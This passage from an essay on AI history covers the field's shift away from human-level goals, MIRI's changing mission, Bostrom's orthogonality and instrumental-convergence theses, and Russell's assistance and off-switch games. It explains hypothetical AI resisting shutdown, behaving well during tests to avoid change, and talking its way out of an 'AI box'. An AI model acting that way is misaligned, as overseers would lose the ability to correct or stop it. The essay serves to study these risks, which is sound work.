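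All of these men wanted the field to return to its original aim, but each had his own idea of how to pursue it. McCarthy's list of missing pieces was a programme for work in logic, which few people outside his school were doing. When he and Minsky said that the field had neglected its deepest problems, they partly meant that it had neglected their own approaches to those problems.

Some of their colleagues thought the aim was mistaken. Patrick Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, pointed out that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds and that programs already outperformed people at many tasks. They saw no need to automate the whole range of human abilities, because "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson replied that employers would always want machines that cost less than people, and that scientists would go on building models of the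 mind to understand it. His economic argument is a good prediction of what people will try to build, but it does not show that they should try to build it.

### The case for shallow methods

The science writer Brian Hayes heard Minsky make his complaint at a mathematics meeting and set out to see whether it was right. In *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012), he compared early and recent programs for playing checkers, translating and answering questions.

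Samuel's checkers program worked towards subgoals, somewhat as a person does. Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began in 1989, did not try to imitate human strategy. It searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and could look up the outcome of any of the 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces. Marion Tinsley, who won every tournament he entered from 1950 to 1994, beat it by four games to two in 1992, with 33 draws. They drew the first six games of a rematch two years later, and then Tinsley withdrew because of illness. By 2007 Schaeffer's group had proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

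Early translation programs relied on dictionaries, and some later ones on grammar and meaning. The statistical method, developed at IBM, used none of these. In a simplified version, the program looks up each word of a French sentence in a large collection of texts that exist in both French and English, such as Canadian government documents. It finds the English words that appear unusually often in the matching sentences, then puts them in the most likely order, based on how often short sequences of words occur in English. When Hayes gave Google Translate the proverb *Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide*, it returned "A scalded cat fears cold water", where a good human translator might have written "Once burned, twice shy".

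Question answering was the weakest of the three. The specialised systems Hayes tried mostly frustrated him. He had more success with an ordinary keyword search, which led him straight to the team that beat the Red Sox on 5 July 1960 (the Orioles, 9 to 4).

Hayes took seriously the objection that Samuel had wanted to learn something about learning, and that a program which wins by looking up the answer has "solved the problem but missed the point". But he found this position "difficult to defend", because methods like Chinook's had proved useful in biology and other areas, while programs modelled on human thought had achieved less. He also doubted that the statistical translator was so alien to us, since children too learn their first language by hearing a great deal of it rather than from dictionaries and grammar books.

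His examples support different conclusions. Chinook's tables of positions are useless outside checkers, though the search method behind them has other uses. The translation method can learn any pair of languages from examples, given enough text, without anyone writing down the knowledge first. That made it more general than expert systems in the respect where they had failed. Hayes found its success exciting and perplexing, because shallow methods were not supposed to work so well. He did not think it had answered Minsky's questions, but he suggested that explaining it might lead researchers back to the deeper problems.

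### A new name for the old aim

By then some researchers had stopped trying to win back the name "artificial intelligence" and had adopted another. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, wanted a title for a book of papers on machines with general abilities. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book appeared in 2007, and annual AGI conferences began the following year. According to a website Nilsson quoted, from an AGI institute that Goertzel chaired, the word "general" marked a contrast with most mainstream AI, whose systems had "very specialized" abilities. Nilsson treated AGI as roughly the same as his own human-level AI. When a group of AGI researchers later drew up a plan for the field, they took their overall goal from his 2005 article.

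Fifty years after McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence", it also covered route planners and film recommendations, and people who meant what he had meant needed an extra word. This is good evidence that the ordinary use of the name had changed, and it also shows that a small group at the edge of the field still held the original aim. In 2010 Legg helped to found DeepMind to pursue it.

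### Whether the field had drifted

Some researchers gave up the founders' aim during these decades. Patrick Hayes and Ford said so openly, and many others came to define AI as a set of useful techniques. In 2010, however, Nilsson still counted human-level AI as the goal of many researchers, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called machine intelligence "the manifest destiny of computer science" in 2003.

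Feigenbaum's case shows how people could sincerely state the aim while their work did little to advance it. Expert systems were a reasonable bet in the 1970s, when it was unclear how much written rules could achieve. By the late 1980s the systems were well known to be brittle, but companies kept writing rules because the rules saved money. Minsky's phrase about dumb specialists accurately described XCON, whose 17,500 rules about computer orders were no help to a program that had to understand anything else.

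It was much less accurate about neural networks. The most general AI systems today are large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful. A single model can translate, write programs, answer questions and play a passable imitation game. These models descend from the kind of research that Minsky named as an example of over-specialisation, even though he had signed the Dartmouth proposal, which listed neuron nets among its problems. The statistical translators that Hayes described were also more like these models than they seemed, since they too chose words partly by what was likely to come next. The three critics were right that few people were working directly on general intelligence, but Minsky was wrong about which narrow specialities could lead to it.

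Nilsson's forecast has held up best. Language models now use search engines, calculators and other specialised programs for tasks they do badly themselves, which is close to what he meant by a habile system.

McCarthy had allowed for something like this outcome. In his slides on the logical approach to AI, he wrote that if logic reached human-level AI, people would understand how to represent the information needed to achieve goals, but that a learning or evolutionary system might get there "without the understanding". Large neural networks brought McCarthy's practical goal for AI much closer than his scientific one. The people who train these networks can measure what the networks do, but cannot yet explain in detail how they do most of it.

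## The institute that was founded to speed up AI and came to oppose it

By the late 1990s most AI researchers had settled for smaller goals than the founders', but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American, still wanted a machine that could improve itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted online at age 20, Yudkowsky (1999) set a deadline of 2010 for building such a machine, though he would have preferred 2005. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed to start with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than people but able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, and then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again.

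He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the building of machines on the scale of molecules, was most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent that. He planned for volunteers to write the core of the program in public, and for companies to pay to develop it further because it could find faults in their software. He expected opposition. He said supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI, or "evade those regulations" if they passed, and that the project could move to Australia or China if necessary.

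In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress towards such a machine. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's successive mission statements, and the last row below comes from MIRI's website.

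| Period | Stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | to develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and foster a research community |
| 2013 | to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and to build one "as necessary" |
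| 2025 | to "help prevent human extinction from the development of artificial superintelligence" |

The institute still wanted to push ahead with AI when it first used the word "Friendly". In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from 2001, Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". In April 2004, a blogger copied the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004).

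The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and paid more attention to risks, but it did not give up building AI. Ben Goertzel, who edited the 2007 book on artificial general intelligence, became its director of research that year, and the institute supported OpenCog, his open-source project to build an AGI. By 2011 the Singularity Institute described its purpose as ensuring that the effects of advanced machine intelligence are "beneficial for society", whoever built it. It then sold its annual conference and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and took its present name in 2013. *The Singularity Wars*, a sympathetic account of the sale, describes the institute as no longer "rushing to develop machine intelligence ASAP".

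### What Yudkowsky had believed

In 1997 Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would be good because it was intelligent. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed his old argument from memory:

1. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore this possibility when deciding what to do.
2. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find out what it is, and a superintelligence might succeed.
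3. We should therefore build one.
4. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity is saying either that this would be the right thing to do, or that nothing is right, in which case building it is not wrong.

The argument works only if any mind that discovers what is right must act on it. He had not noticed that he was assuming this, and later thought he had confused what people mean by "right" with a reason that would compel any mind to act.

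By 2001, Yudkowsky regarded giving an AI a friendly goal as a sensible precaution. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the field's goal as understanding intelligence and creating a mind, and called it "another question" whether that mind would benefit the world. This separated building intelligence from making it safe more clearly than the Dartmouth proposal did, but Yudkowsky still expected one design to achieve both.

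In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he was writing a story about an imaginary physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. He saw that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all steered the future into a small set of possibilities. An artificial mind could do this with a model that predicts the results of its actions and a "utility function", a rule that scores those results. With a different rule, the machine would be just as capable but would steer towards a different future. He now thought that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Writing six years later, he admitted he was unsure of the order of events, and one reader remembered the change as coming about a year earlier.

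### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A planner can use the same methods to cure a disease or to make as many paperclips as possible, so better methods do not give it a better goal. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. For example, a very simple system has no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

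People who believe in objective moral truths may object, as Yudkowsky once would have, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn these truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that such a mind might lack the faculty needed to do this and still plan superbly. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but such a man could still be an excellent planner. The reply succeeds partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. It shows that someone could plan well without moral insight, but not how often the two abilities would develop together.

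*The Obliqueness Thesis* uses that gap to make a better objection. It points to the phrase "could in principle" and argues that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be much more natural and likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly objects that *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's thesis, argues only against the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by people would share one of a few goals. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the thesis matters because it supports the conclusions that people can build a nice AI and that, if they get it wrong, the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". This is enough to refute the young Yudkowsky, but it does not show how likely developers are to get it wrong, which depends on how they train real systems.

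### Why many goals favour gaining power

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents would probably adopt the same few intermediate aims, because these help with so many final goals. His examples include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008.

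A machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death. Suppose that it cares about a single task, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that it has a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that people will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it can disable the switch without reducing its chance of success, the expected value is 0.9. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a similar reason to keep that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips without it. Bostrom noted that an agent might still change its own goals, for example to make its promises believable.

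In the comments on Yudkowsky's account, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a utility function and that nobody has to build one that does. He imagined a world with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them for ever. No ranking of A and B explains this behaviour. Another reader suggested a utility function that gives 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if we may score whole histories, every agent trivially maximises something. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not utility maximisers but stood by his insight.

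Roko was right that a theory that fits every possible behaviour cannot predict that a machine will seek power. The argument about the off switch is a warning only about machines that plan ahead and care about results in the world that people might prevent. Developers have good commercial reasons to build such machines, because a machine that carries a long task through to the end is more useful.

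### A mistake that nobody can correct

Both theses would be less alarming if people could always correct their mistakes. In a paper on machine ethics from the institute, Muehlhauser and Helm describe an AI that improves itself until people can no longer stop it, which would be disastrous if its goals differed from theirs. This scenario relies on Good's intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the main uncertainty as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a machine gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. If the returns are high, the machine could go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone had time to study the stages in between.

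In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared building an AI that one does not understand to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, where good reasons for taking the step do not prevent the explosion. He argued that even the best project in the field could kill everyone. He decided he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write the program, although this lowered his status among people who wanted to see code.

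Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that anyone trying to make an AI friendly without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a cautious group would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, though studying how to build an AGI might provide insights into safety.

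The reply explains why a cautious group should not simply join the race, but not how it could stop the others. MIRI's later history supports much of what Legg said. Its theories were hard to apply to the systems that companies later built, and its leaders came to share his view that safety would take longer.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has raised a different objection. He accepts that people may have only one chance with the first system able to take over, but he thinks they can learn something useful from failures in weaker systems before then. How much they can learn depends on how gradually AI improves. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AGI passed a full Turing test and life as we know it was still going on two years later. He meant a test of every human ability that an hour's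 conversation can reveal, so the chatbots of the past few years do not clearly refute him. But researchers have had years to study these systems, which can hold a good conversation and have not taken over the world.

### Why greater capability is not enough

If these arguments are right, capability research will not produce safety as a by-product. Better planning helps a machine reach the wrong goal as well as the right one. A more accurate model of people may not help either, because a machine can predict what its makers want and still pursue something else. Programmers can tell that a chess program is weak because it loses games, but a capable machine with the wrong goal may have a reason to behave well during testing, to avoid being changed. Good test results therefore become less reassuring as the machine grows more capable.

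Capability still helps somewhat with safety, since a program must understand an instruction to follow it. Yudkowsky's premises imply that someone must also work on the machine's goals, and should finish before the machine becomes too powerful to correct.

### Proofs about ideal agents

Most capability researchers build a system, measure its performance, change it and try again. If an attempt fails, they lose time and money. MIRI did not want to rely on trial and error for a machine that researchers might get to try only once, and between 2013 and 2018 it worked mainly on mathematics. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes the aim as "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs". MIRI's researchers asked how an ideal agent should reason, and expected the answers to help people design real ones.

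One of their problems was how a machine could establish that a more intelligent successor would be safe, which safe self-improvement requires. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It cannot foresee everything a more intelligent successor will do, so it needs a general proof that whatever those axioms prove is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. For any statement S, if the axioms prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true", they already prove S. A machine that could prove the quoted sentence for every S could therefore prove every S, including 0 = 1. It can prove that a weaker set of axioms is sound and approve a successor that uses them, but then each generation must have weaker axioms than the last. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle and held a series of workshops on it and related problems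 from 2012.

Their best-received result concerned uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, so it can't account for a reasonable guess about the trillionth digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues, treats such guesses as prices in a betting market. It gives a procedure for setting the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The procedure is much too slow for any real problem, but it is valuable as a precise standard for good reasoning when there is no time to work everything out.

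Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, which began in 2002, were closer to thought experiments than to laboratory work. He played an AI shut inside a computer and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Both gatekeepers that year did. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine how he persuaded them. Even so, the results are a problem for any plan to control a superintelligence by keeping it behind a single human guard, because an ordinary person was able to talk his way past both gatekeepers.

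Proofs have an advantage over experiments when a mistake would be fatal, but they apply only to machines that satisfy their assumptions. Developers do not write a neural network's goals as a utility function, and its reasoning does not start from axioms. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of MIRI, suggested in 2017 that AI systems which learn from human behaviour might be a more practical route to alignment. MIRI had set out a separate programme for machine learning in 2016, but cut it back in 2017 after two of the programme's researchers left and another took leave.

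### Why MIRI gave up on its research

In 2017 MIRI's leaders saw funding and progress in AI growing quickly, and began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They started new research that involved more engineering, and from 2018 kept much of their work secret by default so that it would not help anyone build dangerous AI. By 2020 safety research was progressing more slowly than they had hoped, both at MIRI and in the rest of the field, and they no longer expected their existing research to produce results in time.

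MIRI's leaders reached this judgement because they thought that capability research was moving faster than alignment research and that MIRI could not close the gap. They did not conclude that the theorems were wrong. Lack of money does not explain the judgement either, since in February 2020 MIRI received its largest grant up to then, $7.7 million over two years. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the secret work deserved a longer trial. Garrabrant and the rest of the team that studied the foundations of agents left in 2024 to work independently.

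Yudkowsky's views on government changed even more than his views on AI. In 1999 he was ready to evade regulation. In 2016 he told the science journalist John Horgan, in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he did not see how any law could delay AI for long when "computers are already ubiquitous". In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause, he wrote in *Time* that the halt to large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide".

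His earlier doubt applies only partly to the way companies now build AI, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialised chips, which are easier for governments to find than ordinary computers. In *Time* he proposed shutting these clusters down and limiting how much computing power anyone may use for training. He wanted to lower the limit over the years, because better methods would let people train equally capable models with less computing power. Part of what he had told Horgan therefore still holds, since the limit would eventually have to cover much more ordinary equipment. He did not expect governments to agree to this. MIRI has since hired people to work on governance, and in 2025 they drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

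### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train these systems rather than design them piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly what the systems end up wanting. The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

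The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a review he posted online, thought this comparison was weak because developers, unlike evolution, can choose what they train a system on, observe it in many artificial situations and look for signs of its goals inside the network. He added that a system whose goals are slightly wrong would not necessarily want to seize power. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the book's argument depended on a sudden leap in ability that it hardly defends, as she explained in her review, *More Was Possible*. With gradual progress, researchers would learn something about each generation of systems from the one before.

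Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because at some point there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and everything researchers know about it will come from weaker systems. An AI may behave differently once it has a real chance of success. This is a good reason not to treat a record of safe behaviour as proof of safety. It does not show that the next system will want to kill anyone, and the claim in the book's title also depends on that. MacAskill's point about looking inside the network matters most here, because a reliable way to read a system's goals would let researchers identify a dangerous system before it could act.

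## Stuart Russell's proposal to change the goal of AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google. Like Yudkowsky, he fears that people will lose control of very capable machines, but he thinks researchers could build such machines safely if they changed the field's definition of success.

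### The standard model

In the prevailing approach, people give a machine an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model. A machine counts as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. For example, a route planner receives a destination and the travel time for each road, and searches for the fastest route. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the objective. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends.

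The standard model works well for a chess program, which can do nothing except choose moves. It works less well for a machine that acts in the world, because people rarely manage to state everything they care about. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The programmer can correct this by rewarding a clean floor instead, but a more capable robot might then lock the family out to keep the floor clean.

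When an objective leaves something out, the machine has no reason to protect it and will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in what the objective includes. A more capable machine finds more opportunities for such trades, and it may also find ways to stop people from correcting the objective. The harm comes from the machine's success, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. A machine can cause this harm without being conscious or developing goals of its own.

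Russell concludes that the standard model, "despite all its achievements, is a mistake". He thinks its definition of intelligence is reasonable for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but that researchers were wrong to apply it to machines.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

Russell helped to organise a meeting on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It was much larger than Michie's meeting at Villa Serbelloni. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people in the group photograph, including DeepMind's three founders, Elon Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. One session covered how and when people might create human-level AI, and another was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Other sessions covered jobs and the law. The organisers invited no journalists and prohibited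 sharing talks without the speaker's permission, so there is little public evidence of who persuaded whom.

An open letter followed within days. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, dates the letter to 11 January and counts more than 70 initial signatories. Over 11,000 people have now signed it. On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research the letter called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

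The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), states that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommends more research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatures are good evidence that safety research had become respectable. They are weak evidence that the signers feared AI, because the letter mentions neither superintelligence nor human extinction and few researchers could object to its recommendations.

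A longer paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave examples of the research. It began with unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then divided the technical work into four problems, each with a short-term and a long-term form.

| Problem | What engineers ask | Short-term example | Long-term example |
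|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Prove that a car's software meets its specification | Prove that a system stays safe after it has rewritten itself many times |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Stop the vacuum cleaner from dumping its dirt | Stop a capable system from seizing control of its own reward signal |
| Security | How can we keep intruders from manipulating it? | Detect attacks on a network | Build "containers" for systems that might do harm |
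| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Hand control of a car back to its driver | Design systems that do not resist being switched off |

The paper treated self-improvement, which the Dartmouth proposal had listed as a goal, as something to make safe. Several of the long-term topics came from MIRI, and the paper put them alongside ordinary software engineering and labour economics. Russell and his co-authors compared long-term research to home insurance, which people buy although their houses will probably not burn down. They also wrote that they "vigorously contest" critics' description of their agenda as "anti-AI".

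### The objections of LeCun and Ng

Eleven months later, some of the field's leading researchers debated these concerns at a symposium during the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reported that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. Ng was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. He considered unemployment the biggest challenge.

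Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had signed the open letter. He considered human-level AI very distant and said he did not really know what the term meant. He also objected that machines would lack "the drives that make humans do bad things to each other", and he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into them.

Shane Legg of DeepMind answered that it is better to look for answers before they are urgently needed. The psychologist Gary Marcus added that people had to prepare for better AI, not only for human-level AI. This was a good reply to Ng, because the robot vacuum cleaner goes wrong even though it is far from human-level.

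LeCun's argument about drives resembles McCarthy's from 1972. It leaves out Omohundro's point that a machine must stay in operation to achieve its goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". LeCun may well be right that machines will not inherit human cruelty or rivalry, but Russell's argument does not assume that they will.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and Russell's colleague at Berkeley, still holds a view much like Ng's. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that letting such talk dominate public debate was very harmful. His complaint is about what deserves attention, so someone could accept it and still think fixed objectives are a bad way to design machines.

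### Three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles for a new kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how people would rank whole futures, including uncertain ones. He counts almost everything people do as behaviour, including what they command or request, what they make, and what they choose to leave alone.

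Researchers had long worked on machines that are uncertain about the state of the world, but had paid little attention to uncertainty about the objective. A mathematical reason for this was that a machine that can never learn more about its objective may as well use the average of all the possible objectives, which makes it behave exactly like a machine with a fixed one. Uncertainty changes the machine's behaviour only if it may get more evidence about the objective, because it may then do better by waiting or asking.

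Inverse reinforcement learning was already a method for learning preferences from behaviour. It infers the reward that would explain what a person does. In this form it has two faults. A robot that sees its owner make coffee each morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the owner acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, whereas an owner who is teaching the robot well would slow down, explain and show where she keeps the spare beans.

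### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, corrected both faults by treating the human and the machine as partners in a game. Russell was one of the four authors. Such a game, now usually called an assistance game, consists of:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the actions change the state;
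- a set Θ of possible human preferences, one of which, θ, is the true one;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the machine's action aᴿ, and θ;
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, so the best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of γᵗR over all time steps t. The robot's reward depends on whether its owner gets coffee, so the robot does not come to want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn.

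In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot can tell only that θ is below 0.5, so it assumes the average of the possible values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot learns that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots also learned more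 from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations of the best route.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same framework to study when a machine would let people switch it off. The machine has a possible action and three choices: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to permit it or press the switch.

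Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that the human knows which.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

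The machine does best to defer, and it has no reason to disable the switch. It treats a shutdown as evidence that the action was bad, whereas the fixed-objective machine in the previous section disabled its switch because it treated a shutdown as an accident that might spoil its task. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

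People also make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, either by stopping a good action or by permitting a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, which is 7 − 13e. Acting at once is worth 1, so deferring is better if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. In this example, the machine should therefore defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than chance.

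A machine that is certain the action is good expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from deferring, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human might make a mistake, the machine expects to do worse by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

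They also derived a general formula for a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human permits the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the machine would have done by itself. If the human presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and the machine gains nothing by deferring. The machine gains more when it is more uncertain and the human is more sensible.

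A machine that has no idea what people want is of little use to them, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues found in simulations that exaggerating the machine's uncertainty reduced the value it produced, and that the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Machines that become too certain

The machine in the example is supposed to learn, and as it learns it has less reason to defer. Suppose new evidence raises its probability that the action is good from 0.7 to 0.99. Acting is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only if the human's error rate, e, is below about 2 per cent. This does little harm if the machine's belief is well founded, but people most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

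Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the only new source of information about the objective. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself. Critics call this the "problem of fully updated deference", the title of an Arbital article cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). A machine that has learned everything it can from people has no reason to obey them, even if it is still uncertain about the objective.

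The machine may also learn the wrong preferences. Russell gives the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess. If the machine assumes that people always choose the best way to get what they want, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. Watching more games does not correct this mistake, because the machine interprets each one the same way. A similar failure can occur if the designers leave people's real preferences out of the set Θ. The machine then gives those preferences a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Russell's guarantee that such a machine will benefit people therefore depends on assumptions about its starting beliefs.

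To avoid these errors, the machine needs a good model of human mistakes. The formula above assumes that the machine's belief follows a bell curve, and Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues mostly modelled a human who errs less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which came out of a MIRI-sponsored workshop, called these assumptions "typically not realistic" and worked out the machine's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. Designers would still have to find out what pattern of errors real people make.

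Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that people could give useful feedback to a much more intelligent machine. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have preferences about food, but it has never been abroad, and even after the move it will hardly understand what happened. In the off-switch example, e would be close to 0.5 for the decisions that matter most, and the machine would do better to act without asking. I think this is the most serious objection to the proposal, because it applies even if the machine wants only what is best for us and has a perfect model of our mistakes.

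### People who disagree or change their minds

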